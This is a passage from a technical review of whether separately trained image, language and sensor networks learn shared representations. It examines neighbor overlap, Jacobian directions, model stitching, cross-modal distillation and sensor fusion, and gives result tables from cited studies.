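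The ceiling is also hard for a language model to reach, because two image networks receive identical photographs while a language model receives only Gemini's descriptions of them. Koepke and colleagues point out that language models agreed closely with one another about the descriptions, with within-class correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so the text has a consistent fine structure. But this doesn't establish that the structure includes the visual details. If a language model's features are an average over all the words in a 500-word description, several models could lose the same details and still agree.

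Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the shared structure takes up more than a few directions, at least when measured by neighbor overlap. They compressed both networks' features for Wikipedia pictures and captions to progressively fewer directions. Keeping about 100 directions, out of the 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models, preserved most of the overlap, but very strong compression destroyed it. So three directions, which give the best agreement on the ranking of distances, aren't enough to identify neighbors, even in a collection of 1,024.

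### Objects, word order and ambiguous pictures

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) altered photographs and captions to test what the agreement between image and language models depends on. They scored how well a linear predictor could compute one network's features from the other's. Turning the photographs gray or rotating them by 15 degrees did not significantly lower the scores in most comparisons. Cutting out the background lowered them, and cutting out the foreground objects lowered them more. The agreement therefore depends more on what is in the scene than on its colors or orientation.

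Changing the captions affected only the scores for predicting text features from images. Keeping just the nouns lowered these scores moderately, and scrambling the word order lowered them most. But the larger drop may only mean that the model processes scrambled text badly, as with the damaged captions described earlier.

He and colleagues also found that averaging the features of several captions for the same picture raised the scores, up to about ten captions. Each caption leaves out different things, so an average probably covers more of the scene and depends less on one writer's choice of words. This supports the view that part of the mismatch comes from using single captions.

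He and colleagues argue that the agreement extends to fine distinctions. When people chose between two pictures generated from the same prompt, the pictures they preferred matched the prompts' text features better. But people may have preferred those pictures because they showed more of what the prompt asked for, such as an object missing from the other picture. A broad representation of the scene could be enough to capture such a difference.

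Alignment between image and language models also varies from picture to picture. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) rotated the features of four image networks into a common space and measured how far apart the networks placed each of the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. On the pictures where the image networks agreed most, alignment with language models was up to twice as high as on the others. Hosseini and colleagues don't identify what these pictures have in common. They may show one clear object, which would be easy to recognize and describe.

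### Do better language models still align better?

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implies that alignment should keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, using the original 1,024 pictures and ten neighbors. They fitted a line to the models from Huh and colleagues' study, then checked whether it predicted the alignment of newer models. Each newer model beat the strongest of the old ones on at least one benchmark.

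The trend did not continue on four tests of reasoning and knowledge. R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, so the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average. The newer models had become much better at the tests without aligning more closely with DINOv2. Leaving out models with extra training to follow instructions or reason did not restore the trend. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49.

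Herbst and colleagues reply that Wikipedia captions are too short and noisy to test the newer models. They compared 21 language models with the image network DINOv3 on several collections and correlated alignment with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 |
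| DOCCI, summarized to a tenth of the length | 0.59 |

The summaries show that length alone doesn't explain the difference. Herbst and colleagues think it depends on whether a caption is clean and describes what is visible. The correlation was even higher for a science test, at 0.73, but was not significant for arithmetic problems, which depend less on knowledge of the visible world.

Both results can be true because the two groups tested different things. Herbst and colleagues correlated alignment with ability across all their models, including some as old as the first LLaMA models. Alignment could rise steeply among the weaker models, level off among the strongest, and still give a correlation of 0.66. Koepke and colleagues tested for that leveling off, but on Wikipedia captions. Repeating their test with the DOCCI captions would settle the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues also used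 ten neighbors among 1,024 items, so they measured the broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept and did not test fine neighborhoods.

With good captions, separately trained image and language models had neighbor overlap scores above 0.3, higher than those of CLIP and a similar system, SigLIP 2, whose image and text networks were trained together. For comparison, models with the same kind of input reached about 0.5. Training two networks to match each picture with its own caption evidently doesn't guarantee that they will agree on the other neighbors.

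### Directions that change the output

The studies so far compare how networks arrange their inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead compares how the features affect the output, which bears more directly on what information the networks rely on.

If one adds a small vector to the features in a middle layer of a language model, the scores of all possible next words change a little. For each word, there is one direction that raises its score the most. Murphy and Brostow find it by calculating how the last layer responds to tiny changes in the middle layer. These responses form a table of derivatives called the Jacobian, J, which they average over many texts. The direction for a word is then

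v = Jᵀu,

where u holds the weights that turn the last layer's features into that word's score. An image classifier has a direction of this kind for each of its classes.

The most relevant test used 23 language models and 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes without any text. It went as follows:

1. Compute the direction for each class in the image classifier and for the class's name in the language model.
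2. Use nearly 600 of the classes to fit one rotation from the language model's directions to the classifier's.
3. Set aside 120 other classes for testing, and leave their close relatives out of the fitting as well.
4. Rotate the language model's direction for a test class, add it to the classifier's features for 500 photographs, and measure how much the score for that class rises compared with the other classes.

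On average, the odds of the test class rose about twentyfold relative to the other classes. A rotation fitted to mismatched names had almost no effect. The procedure also worked in reverse: a classifier's direction made a language model more likely to produce the name of the class. Both effects appeared in all 437 pairs of models.

For networks that predict words or classes, the theory described earlier guarantees a match only up to a linear map, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate. Murphy and Brostow cite *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) for a stronger guarantee, that certain networks trained on paired views of the same thing match up to a rotation. In Murphy and Brostow's own experiment, the rotation did about 85% as well as the best linear map, so allowing stretching and skewing added little.

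But the match was only partial. On a logarithmic scale, the classifier's own direction for a class raised that class's score more than four times as much as the rotated direction did. About two-thirds of the rise also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. A rotated direction for one breed of dog would thus mostly make the classifier favor dogs in general, and only sometimes that breed over other breeds.

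This is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' results. The experiment tests for agreement about categories, which Koepke and colleagues also found. It can't show whether two networks arrange individual photographs in the same way, because each direction stands for a whole word or class, averaged over many inputs. The spillover to related classes suggests that much of the agreement about categories is broad too. The intervention also shows that the matching directions influence the answers. Neighbor overlap can't show this, because two networks could agree about neighbors because of features that neither uses to produce its answers.

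The two kinds of evidence give different results for DINOv2. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without labels, to give them outputs. The resulting directions matched those of language models less well than the directions of networks with random layers did. Yet DINOv2 is the image network whose neighbors match those of language models in most of the studies above. Murphy and Brostow conclude that directions match only when the whole network is trained to produce meaningful outputs, such as words or classes. The ImageNet classifiers were trained without text, but people chose and named their classes, so some of the agreement may come from those categories rather than from the photographs alone.

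The researchers also tested networks trained on pictures and text together. They took a direction for "elephant" minus "dog" from a text-only language model and rotated it into the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL, where it could make the model report an elephant in a photograph of a dog. When they added such directions to only one half of a picture, the reported object changed only in that half in 92% of tests. This shows that the directions affect what the model detects at a particular place, but it is weaker evidence about whether separately trained networks learn the same information, because Qwen3-VL trained on both pictures and text.

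### Similar complexity without matching directions

*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) compared DINOv2 with MiniLM, a small text network, on 1,000 photographs with five captions each. Sarkar linked every photograph to its 15 nearest neighbors, did the same for the captions, and calculated the patterns that vary most smoothly along the links. The smoothest pattern might change gradually from indoor to outdoor scenes, while later ones capture finer differences. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, a number that measures how quickly the pattern varies.

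The two sets of eigenvalues were nearly the same, with an average difference of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the patterns did not match. On average, less than 5% of a pattern in the photographs carried over to the pattern with the same number in the captions, whereas most of it should if the two corresponded. Sarkar concludes that the networks have similarly complex representations but organize them along different directions.

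The first half of this conclusion is weak evidence that the networks share information. Shuffling which caption goes with which photograph would not change the eigenvalues, so two networks could have similar eigenvalues even if they had processed unrelated material. Sarkar also notes that part of the similarity may come from how the links were constructed.

The second half seems to contradict Koepke and colleagues, who found good agreement in the three largest directions, but the two tests measure different things. Koepke and colleagues compared the distances that those directions produce together, which stay the same if the directions rotate among themselves. Sarkar's test requires the patterns to match one by one. Two patterns that vary at nearly the same speed can easily swap places or mix, and the test then fails even though the networks distinguish the same scenes.

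Sarkar also fitted a rotation directly to the features, using some of the photographs and their captions as known pairs, and then counted how often a photograph's own caption ranked first:

| Known pairs used for fitting | Correct caption ranked first |
|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 500 | 55.5% |

These percentages cover all 1,000 photographs, apparently including the ones used for fitting, so the last figure is weaker evidence than it looks that a rotation relates the two networks. The photographs used for fitting make up 2%, 10% and 50% of the total, which is close to the scores. If the rotation matched every known pair correctly, it found the right caption for only 55 of the other 500 photographs, or 11%. That is still about a hundred times what chance would give, so the two networks do have something in common that a rotation can find, even though their smoothest patterns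 don't line up one by one. Testing the rotation on new photographs would show how much they have in common.

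## Joining the layers of separately trained networks

The comparisons so far measure how similar two networks' features are. Stitching is a more practical test because it checks whether one network can use the other's features. For about a decade, researchers often took successful stitching as a sign that the two networks had learned the same information, although, as noted earlier, networks that rely on very different cues can also be stitched successfully.

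### How stitching works

The network that supplies the early layers is called the sender, and the one that supplies the late layers is the receiver. The procedure is:

1. Train both networks separately and freeze their weights.
2. Cut both networks. Keep the sender's layers before its cut and the receiver's layers after its cut.
3. Put a small new layer between them, usually one that can only compute weighted sums.
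4. Train this layer alone, using the labels of the task.
5. Measure how accurate the joined network is on new samples, and compare this with the receiver's own accuracy.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the difference the stitching penalty:

penalty = min L(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − L(A)

Here A is the receiver, B is the sender, L is the error, and the minimum is over the small layers s that the researcher allows. A penalty of zero means the receiver works as well with the sender's features as with its own.

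### Why success seemed to show shared information

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching to test whether two image networks capture the same visual information. Lenc and Vedaldi replaced early layers of AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of ImageNet photographs, with those of another network, and joined the two networks with a stitching layer. The error stayed at 43% when they replaced only the first layer. When they replaced the first five, it rose to 50% if the other network had also learned from ImageNet, and to 65% if it had learned to recognize places. Without a stitching layer, the error was above 99%. They concluded that early layers are generic and largely interchangeable, while later ones are more specific to a task.

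Bansal and colleagues joined networks that had learned ImageNet from labels to networks that had learned most of their features without labels, and the error rose by at most about 5 percentage points. They took this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations, as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel.

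Their argument depends on the stitching layer being too simple to solve the task. To check this, they used an untrained network as the sender, and the penalty was high, especially at deep layers. They also pointed out that stitching has an advantage over CKA, because adding a thousand random features to a representation lowers its CKA with other representations, while a stitching layer can give those features zero weight.

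Early studies found problems with stitching. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small image network could replace a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspected that the stitching layer was producing features different from those the receiving network normally uses, which happened to give the right answers. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that stitching trained on the task's labels fails basic checks, such as identifying which layers of two networks correspond.

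### Colors, digits and clustered noise

Smith and colleagues tested the interpretation by stitching together networks that they knew relied on different cues. They trained one network to identify handwritten digits on randomly colored backgrounds, and another to identify the background color behind random digits. They then joined the color network's early layers to the digit network's late layers, using images in which each digit always had its own background color. The digit network alone classified 97.8% of these images correctly, and the joined network classified 99.9% correctly.

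In this result, the receiver may still have relied on shape, because the color network's early layers may preserve the digit's shape even though that network doesn't use it. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They trained a new sender to classify plain patches of color, and trained the stitching layer only on patches, so the joined network received no information about shape. The receiver had learned gray digits, which it classified with 99.0% accuracy. The joined network classified 100% of the patches correctly at every cut, labeling red patches 0 and green ones 1.

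They also got stitching to work without a sender network. They picked ten random points, one per class, generated 6,000 artificial samples around each, and fed these samples to the digit network through a stitching layer.

The 99.0% and 100% results are not quite comparable, since plain patches are easier to classify than handwriting. An untrained sender also reached 100% on the patches, so Bansal and colleagues' control would have shown that this success didn't depend on what the sender had learned. But the control only detects cases where the classes are already easy to separate in the input, so it can't detect when two trained networks have each learned to separate the classes by a different cue.

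Stitching also failed to show which network had the better features. Bansal and colleagues had proposed that a sender is better if it improves the receiver. By that standard, each network was better than the other. The network trained on plain patches raised the digit network's accuracy on colored digits from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the digit network raised the patch network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. Even joining the digit network to itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so the stitching layer does more than translate features.

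### Bird songs and photographs

Smith and colleagues then tried larger networks. One receiver had learned to recognize ten bird species from spectrograms of their songs, and its sender was an ImageNet network that received photographs from ten classes. In another test, the receiver was the ImageNet network itself, and its input was random noise in 1,000 clusters. The table gives accuracy in percent:

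| Where the networks were joined | Photographs into the bird-song network | Noise into the ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest cut | 15.4 | 4.8 |
| Second cut | 19.0 | 4.1 |
| Third cut | 25.0 | 96.6 |
| Fourth cut | 46.2 | 100 |
| Fifth cut | 75.6 | 100 |
| Just before the last layer | 88.4 | 100 |
| Receiver on its own task | 78.0 | 76.1 |

Accuracy on photographs exceeded the bird-song network's own accuracy only at the final cut, where this is least surprising. Let h be the sender's features, S the stitching layer's weights and W the weights of the receiver's last layer. Leaving out constants, the logits are WSh. W has far more columns than rows, so for any linear probe P on the sender's features, there is nearly always an S for which WS = P. Stitching just before the last layer is therefore the same as fitting a linear probe to the sender, and the receiver contributes nothing.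 The 88.4% accuracy shows only that an ImageNet network's features separate ten classes of photographs. The noise result is harder to dismiss because stitching also worked at cuts where several of the receiver's layers remained.

### How a small layer assigns clusters to classes

Smith and colleagues attribute their results to clustering. If the sender's features form one tight cluster per class, the stitching layer only has to move each cluster to a point that the receiver's remaining layers assign to the right class. For cluster centers m₁, m₂, … and target points t₁, t₂, …, a matrix S with Smᵢ = tᵢ for every class exists whenever the centers are linearly independent, regardless of what produced the clusters. Linear independence is almost certain when there are many more features than classes.

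It doesn't matter which cluster goes where, either. Smith and colleagues joined a digit network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. At the later cuts, the joined network was about as accurate on the shifted labels as the original was on the true ones. But spreading out the noise clusters made them harder to separate, and accuracy in one test fell from 99.7% to 96.0%.

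For sensor networks with the same labels, this makes ordinary stitching nearly useless as evidence that the networks use common cues. Any network that classifies modes of transport must separate them somewhere, and neural collapse pushes its last hidden layer toward one cluster for each mode. If we fed the accelerometer network's features into the magnetometer network's last layer, we should get an F1 score of about 89%, which is the accelerometer network's own score. In the other direction, we should get the magnetometer network's own score of about 67%. We would get these scores whether both networks detected a train by its vibration or only one did.

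Almudévar and Ortega reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They prove that if the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of its features, stitching can be lossless exactly when the sender's features contain all the information about the label that the receiver's do. The theorem concerns information about the label, not the input. In the colored digits, color and shape both identify the label, so two networks can be equivalent for that task even if one uses only color and the other only shape.

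### Keeping the receiver's invariances

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair the test. A network's invariances are the changes to an input that leave its features the same. A color network should give a red 3 and a red 7 nearly the same features, while a digit network should not. Ordinary stitching never tests this, so they changed how the stitching layer learns:

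1. Take a training image and record the sender's features at the cut.
2. Start from random pixels and adjust them until the sender's features nearly match the recorded ones. The new image may look nothing like the original, but the sender can hardly tell them apart.
3. Give the new image to the complete receiver and record its response.
4. Train the stitching layer so that the joined network gives the same response to the new image.
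5. Test the joined network on ordinary images.

If both networks use the same cues, the receiver should respond to each new image much as it does to the original, and the stitching layer learns a useful mapping. If the receiver uses cues that the sender doesn't, its responses to the new images bear little relation to its responses to the originals. The stitching layer then learns from meaningless targets and fails on ordinary images.

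They score the result by how well the joined network's class probabilities h match the receiver's own probabilities g for the same image:

agreement = g·h / max(g·g, h·h)

This measure equals 1 if the probabilities are identical. It is stricter than accuracy because the joined network must also reproduce the receiver's uncertainty and errors.

In the main experiment, the receiver was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and one sender was trained on copies with a few added pixels whose color indicated the class. The test images contained both the ordinary objects and the colored pixels. The two networks agreed closely in the deep layers under ordinary stitching, but their agreement soon fell to chance under the new procedure. A network that differed from the receiver only in its random starting point kept much more of its agreement. When the stitching layer was trained on the true labels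 instead, agreement stayed high even with the artificial images. These images therefore still contained the information the sender needed, so the drop must have come from the receiver's response to them.

Another test used colored pixels that were not in either network's training data. Ordinary stitching layers learned to rely on these pixels. The new procedure greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing.

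Two networks can score low even if they use the same cues. Ordinary image networks have many accidental invariances, so an artificial image that fools one may not fool another that relies on the same real features. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that networks trained to resist small malicious changes to their inputs agreed with one another much more than ordinary networks did, as one would expect if accidental invariances lower the score. One version of the procedure couldn't properly join one of their larger networks even to itself. They tested only image classifiers and left other modalities to future work.

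### A version for different sensors

The procedure doesn't carry over directly to different sensors, because an artificial accelerometer signal has no matching magnetic recording to give the magnetometer network in step 3. A simulator could supply one by changing parts of the journey that don't affect the accelerometer network's output and calculating both signals. With real data, one could compare nearest neighbors by finding pairs of minutes that the accelerometer network represents almost identically and checking whether the magnetometer network does too.

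A more practical option is to train the stitching layer on paired recordings to reproduce the receiver's own features instead of the labels. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BioX-Bridge*, did this with pretrained networks for four body signals: heart activity (ECG), brain activity (EEG), muscle activity (EMG) and the pulse measured by light (PPG). They trained a small bridge between two frozen networks so that the receiver's final features came out as if it had received its own signal. The bridge used no labels. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that the network identifies, in percent:

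| Task | Sender's signal | Receiver's signal | Joined network | Receiver alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or wake | Heart | Brain | 60.1 | 80.1 | 50 |
| | Brain | Heart | 62.6 | 63.5 | 50 |
| Freezing while walking (Parkinson's disease) | Muscle | Brain | 72.2 | 72.2 | 50 |
| | Brain | Muscle | 68.0 | 87.6 | 50 |
| Stress | Pulse | Heart | 49.6 | 49.5 | 33 |
| | Heart | Pulse | 52.0 | 63.0 | 33 |

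For each task, one direction lost almost nothing and the other lost 11 to 20 points. This is what we would expect if one signal contains most of the other's information about the task, plus some of its own. But in the stress task with the pulse as input, the joined network matched the receiver's balanced accuracy and had a lower average F1 score (42% against 51%), so it made different mistakes. The receiver's features also cluster by class, so a bridge could score well by reproducing only the clusters.

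Re-pairing samples within each class would show whether a stitching layer relies on more than the class label. Suppose that 60% of the variance in the magnetometer network's features comes from the mode of transport, 30% from speed and 10% from the motor's field. A stitching layer can predict 60% of the variance if the accelerometer network encodes only the mode, and 90% if it also encodes speed. Training and testing the layer on minutes of data re-paired within each mode would give 60% in both cases. Any advantage of the true pairing must therefore come from information finer than the label.

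To be informative across sensors, a stitching test should match the receiver's features, use new recordings in both directions, and repeat the measurement after re-pairing within classes. It should also cut the networks before the last hidden layer to limit the effect of neural collapse. An untrained sender, which *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests using to measure unwanted learning, would show how much of the match is possible without training the sender. To test whether the receiver relies on the matched information, one can feed the predicted features through its remaining layers and check whether it makes the same mistakes on the same minutes.

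Li and colleagues got better results by matching the receiver's final features than by matching its features at the cut, because small errors at the cut can grow in later layers. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports the same result for DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Matching final features is better for building a working system, but matching at the cut is a stricter test of whether the features themselves correspond.

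### When a stitch fails

Stitching can fail for several reasons. A suitable mapping may exist that training didn't find. In one of Smith and colleagues' tests with noise, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitching layer's starting weights. The features may also contain the right information in a form that weighted sums can't translate.

A join may also fail because the sender is worse at its task. Smith and colleagues could not join a network trained on stylized photographs, whose textures no longer reveal the class, to an ordinary ImageNet network. The best joined network reached 49% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 76%. But the sender by itself classified only 56% of stylized photographs correctly, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the two networks use the same cues. Stitching in the opposite direction succeeded at four of the six cuts.

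When a stitch fails, a probe on the sender's features can narrow down the cause. If the probe predicts the label as well as the receiver does, the information is present and the problem is the mapping. The redshift probes that failed when researchers moved them between telescopes were such a case, and they had no trained layer to correct even a constant shift. If more flexible probes fail too, the sender's features probably lack the information. Researchers can then test whether the sensor recorded it at all by training a new network on the raw signal to make the missing distinction. If a well-trained network can't use accelerometer data to tell a bicycle from an electric bicycle, the stitch probably failed because of the sensor. If it can, the original network had access to the information but didn't keep it.

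## What distillation and sensor fusion show about redundancy

Cross-modal distillation trains a network on one sensor to imitate a network that uses another, and sensor fusion combines the networks of several sensors. Both are meant to raise accuracy, and their results depend partly on how much information the sensors share.

In distillation, one network, the student, is trained to imitate another, the teacher. After training, the student receives only its own sensor's signal. If it can reproduce what the teacher computes for new recordings, then by the data-processing inequality its signal must contain that information. A rise in the student's accuracy is weaker evidence, because students often improve even when the teacher uses the same sensor. This happens because a teacher's answer of 90% train and 9% subway is more informative than the label "train". If the student can't reproduce what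 the teacher computes, its signal may still contain the information, because the student may not have learned to extract it.

If fusing the networks gives more accurate results than the best single network, the other networks must add something. They may have unique information or estimate the same thing with different errors.

### Which features a student can learn

A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a more accurate student. Xue, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Modality Focusing Hypothesis*, trained a small network to recognize spoken digits in noisy recordings. The network was 68.4% accurate without a teacher and 70.1% accurate with a teacher that used only sound and was itself 84.6% accurate. With a teacher that used both sound and images, it reached only 69.7%, even though that teacher was 91.6% accurate.

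Xue and colleagues explain this by dividing the features that determine the label, which they call decisive, into general ones that are present in both modalities and specific ones that are present in only one. The general share is

γ = d₀ / (d₀ + d₁ + d₂),

where d₀ is the number of general decisive features, and d₁ and d₂ are the numbers specific to each modality. Their modality focusing hypothesis is that a student does better when more of the decisive features its teacher uses are general. A student can't learn to use a feature that its own input lacks, however much that feature helps the teacher.

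They suggest that the digit data have few general features because the dataset pairs each image with a random recording of the same digit. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues considered similar data redundant because they counted the digit as shared information, but the student network already gets the digit from the label.

To test the hypothesis, Xue and colleagues generated pairs of inputs made of random numbers, 25 for the teacher and 50 for the student. Ten numbers in each input were decisive, meaning they counted toward the weighted sum that the label depended on. They varied how many of the ten appeared in both inputs, from none to all. The teacher and student were simple linear classifiers with 200 training samples. Distillation didn't help when the inputs shared few decisive numbers. When they shared all ten, the student beat one trained without a teacher by 2.1%. The teacher's own accuracy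 barely changed.

The 2.1% doesn't measure how much information the inputs share. At full overlap, the student's input completely determines the label, so with enough training samples the student wouldn't need a teacher. The teacher probably helps because it has to find the ten decisive numbers among only 25 rather than 50, so it learns more from 200 samples.

Another version of the experiment separates the teacher's accuracy from what it can pass on. Xue and colleagues compared an ordinary teacher with one that received only the general decisive features. The table gives accuracy in percent:

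| γ | Ordinary teacher | General-only teacher | Student without a teacher | Student of ordinary teacher | Student of general-only teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.50 | 89.6 | 73.4 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| 0.75 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 77.7 |

The general-only teachers were 10 to 25 points less accurate, yet their students did slightly better.

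Xue and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the student's mismatch with the teacher on the training data, for linear classifiers with two classes. This limit shrinks as γ rises. But they assume that the dot products between samples, which CKA also compares, become more alike in the two modalities as γ rises, so the proof already assumes much of the link it is meant to explain.

For real data, Xue and colleagues ranked the features of trained teachers by how much general decisive information they seemed to contain, then set some of them to zero. They did this for emotions in recorded speech and for events in online videos. The table gives the students' accuracy for emotions and average precision for events, in percent:

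| Task | Teacher → student | All features | Most general removed | Random ones removed | Least general removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Sound → images | 77.2 | 42.7 | 64.8 | 78.3 |
| Events | Sound → video | 38.8 | 28.7 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Events | Video → sound | 58.9 | 31.3 | 57.0 | 59.5 |

The last column bears most directly on separately trained networks. Removing features from a teacher should normally make it worse, but these students improved. This suggests the teachers, each trained on one modality, relied partly on features that the other modality lacks. But the gains are only about a point, and Xue and colleagues tried several amounts of removal, which makes small gains easier to find. The large drops are less informative because removing the most general features may also have made the teachers much worse at their own task.

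A test on indoor scenes avoids that problem. The student labeled the objects in color images, and the teacher used depth images, which record the distance to each point. An ordinary depth teacher raised the student's score from 46.4% to 46.9%. A teacher trained to handle both depth and color images with the same weights was about as accurate on the task (37.5% against 37.3%), but its student reached 47.9%. Some of that improvement may have come from the teacher's training on color images, the student's own modality.

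### A pulse network teaches a motion network

In *Wearable Accelerometer Foundation Models for Health via Knowledge Distillation*, Abbaspourazad, Mishra and colleagues (2024) at Apple trained a student to match its teacher's features rather than its answers. The teacher used the Apple Watch's optical pulse signal, which tracks blood flow by shining green light into the skin. The student used the watch's accelerometer, which picks up the tiny body movements that each heartbeat causes when the wearer sits still. The researchers had 20 million paired one-minute recordings from about 172,000 people, all from periods with little movement.

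Their procedure used no labels:

1. Train the pulse network by hiding 80% of each recording and having the network fill in the rest. Then freeze it.
2. Train the acceleration network so that its features for each minute resemble the pulse network's features for the same minute and differ from those for other minutes.
3. Take new people, and use the acceleration network's features for each minute to search for the matching pulse recording among about 19,000 candidates.

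For comparison, they separately trained another acceleration network to fill in hidden parts of the acceleration signal. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled its features to fit the pulse network's as closely as possible, and ran the same search.

| Acceleration network | Correct recording ranked first | Average rank of correct recording |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from the pulse network | 99.17% | 1.02 |
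| Trained separately, then aligned | 0.18% | 2,809 |
| Chance | 0.01% | 9,552 |

Searching in the other direction, from pulse to acceleration, gave 99.17% and 0.31%.

The distilled network received only acceleration data from the new people, so that signal must contain enough information to identify the matching pulse recording. Each person had 19 recordings on average, so a network that recognized only the person would pick the right recording about 5% of the time. The two signals must therefore share information about individual minutes, probably including the timing of heartbeats.

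The separately trained network had access to the same information as the pulse network but organized it differently, which shows that two signals can share information without producing similar representations. The separately trained networks still had something in common, since the correct recording ranked ahead of about 85% of the candidates on average. Coarser facts, such as the person's age or approximate heart rate, could account for this.

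Separate training also left heart rate harder to read out from the acceleration network. Linear probes for heart rate had an average error of 4.47 beats per minute on the separately trained network and 1.19 on the distilled one, so the networks differed in more than how they arranged the information. Another separately trained acceleration network, which had learned to recognize altered copies of a recording, had an error of 2.33. Abbaspourazad and colleagues reported retrieval only for the weaker of the two separately trained networks, so 0.18% may understate how similar such networks can be. A linear map more flexible than a rotation might also have found more similarity.

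Nearly perfect retrieval doesn't show that the distilled network learned everything the pulse network did, because picking one recording out of 19,000 takes only about 14 bits of information. The pulse network's heart-rate error was 0.34 beats per minute, less than a third of the distilled network's.

When Abbaspourazad and colleagues trained both networks together instead of freezing the pulse network, the acceleration network's heart-rate error nearly doubled, to 2.36. They suggest that the pulse network, once free to change, learned simpler features because the acceleration signal contains less information. Joint training can therefore make two networks' features match by removing detail.

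Results are similar for motion sensors worn on different parts of the body. In *Learning from the Best*, Fortes Rey, Suh and Lukowicz (2022) trained networks to recognize activities from one sensor on the chest, ankle or wrist, with help from a second sensor available only during training. On people not seen in training, the average F1 score was 0.52 for networks trained on one sensor alone, 0.63 for those trained with the second sensor's help, and 0.73 for a network that used all the sensors. So about half the advantage of having every sensor was available from a single sensor, but the network trained alone hadn't learned to use it. Most of the gain came from training both sensors' networks with a shared classifier, which also gives that classifier more examples to learn from.

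The largest gain for a single activity was in the wrist network's F1 score for walking downstairs, which rose by 0.40 with help from the ankle sensor during training. Fortes Rey and colleagues explain that leg movements reach the wrist only weakly and that gestures often mask them. A wrist network trained alone may therefore learn to rely on arm movements, even though its signal also contains some of the information an ankle network would use.

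### Does a second phone sensor help?

After their CCA experiment, Moreau and colleagues suggested that adding many sensors may be unnecessary if their networks compute similar information. Their separate fusion study provides a test. They compared 13 ways to combine the phone sensors and found that most did about equally well. These are the validation F1 scores, in percent, for averaging the networks' logits, with equal weights or with weights learned for each sensor:

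| Sensors | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer alone | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Accelerometer and gyroscope | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Accelerometer and magnetometer | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| All three | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| All three and orientation | 92.8 | 93.0 |

The magnetometer helped more than the gyroscope, although it is much less accurate on its own. We would expect this if the gyroscope mostly repeats the accelerometer's information about motion while the magnetometer adds different information. The difference is only about a point, though, and scores for the same setup varied by around half a point between training runs.

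Moreau and colleagues expected the orientation signal to add little because it contains much the same information as the gyroscope, and it added almost nothing. This makes it less likely that the other gains came merely from averaging more networks, which can improve accuracy even when they all use the same sensor. Averaging two accelerometer networks trained from different random starting points would test that explanation directly.

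On the challenge's separate test data, the best combination scored 90.0%, compared with 87.4% for the accelerometer alone. Moreau and colleagues conclude that the gain may not justify the energy the extra sensors use. That is a reasonable engineering judgment, but such a small gain doesn't show that the sensors supply the same information.

### Same information, independent noise

A short calculation shows why gains from fusion are hard to interpret. Suppose a sensor's network gives a score of +1 when the phone is on a train and −1 when it isn't, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.78. If a positive score means "train", the network is right 90% of the time. Now add a second sensor that measures exactly the same thing equally well, but with independent noise. Averaging the two scores leaves the signal at +1 or −1 and divides the noise by √2. The accuracy becomes

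Φ(√2 / 0.78) ≈ 96.5%,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. The error rate falls by almost two-thirds, although the second sensor detects nothing new. If the two sensors' noise has a correlation of 0.5, accuracy is only about 93%, and if the noise is identical, it stays at 90%.

Under the definition Liang and colleagues use, neither sensor has any unique information, because each score relates to the label in exactly the same way, so the entire gain counts as synergy. It also depends on combining scores rather than final answers. With only two yes-or-no answers, a disagreement is a tie, and guessing between them leaves accuracy at 90%.

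A weak sensor may add little even if its errors are completely independent. If the second sensor alone is right only 70% of the time, the best weighted average of the two scores is right about 92% of the time. So the magnetometer's network could make very different errors from the accelerometer's and still contribute little. These figures are for a yes-or-no question, so they can't be compared exactly with F1 scores for eight modes of transport.

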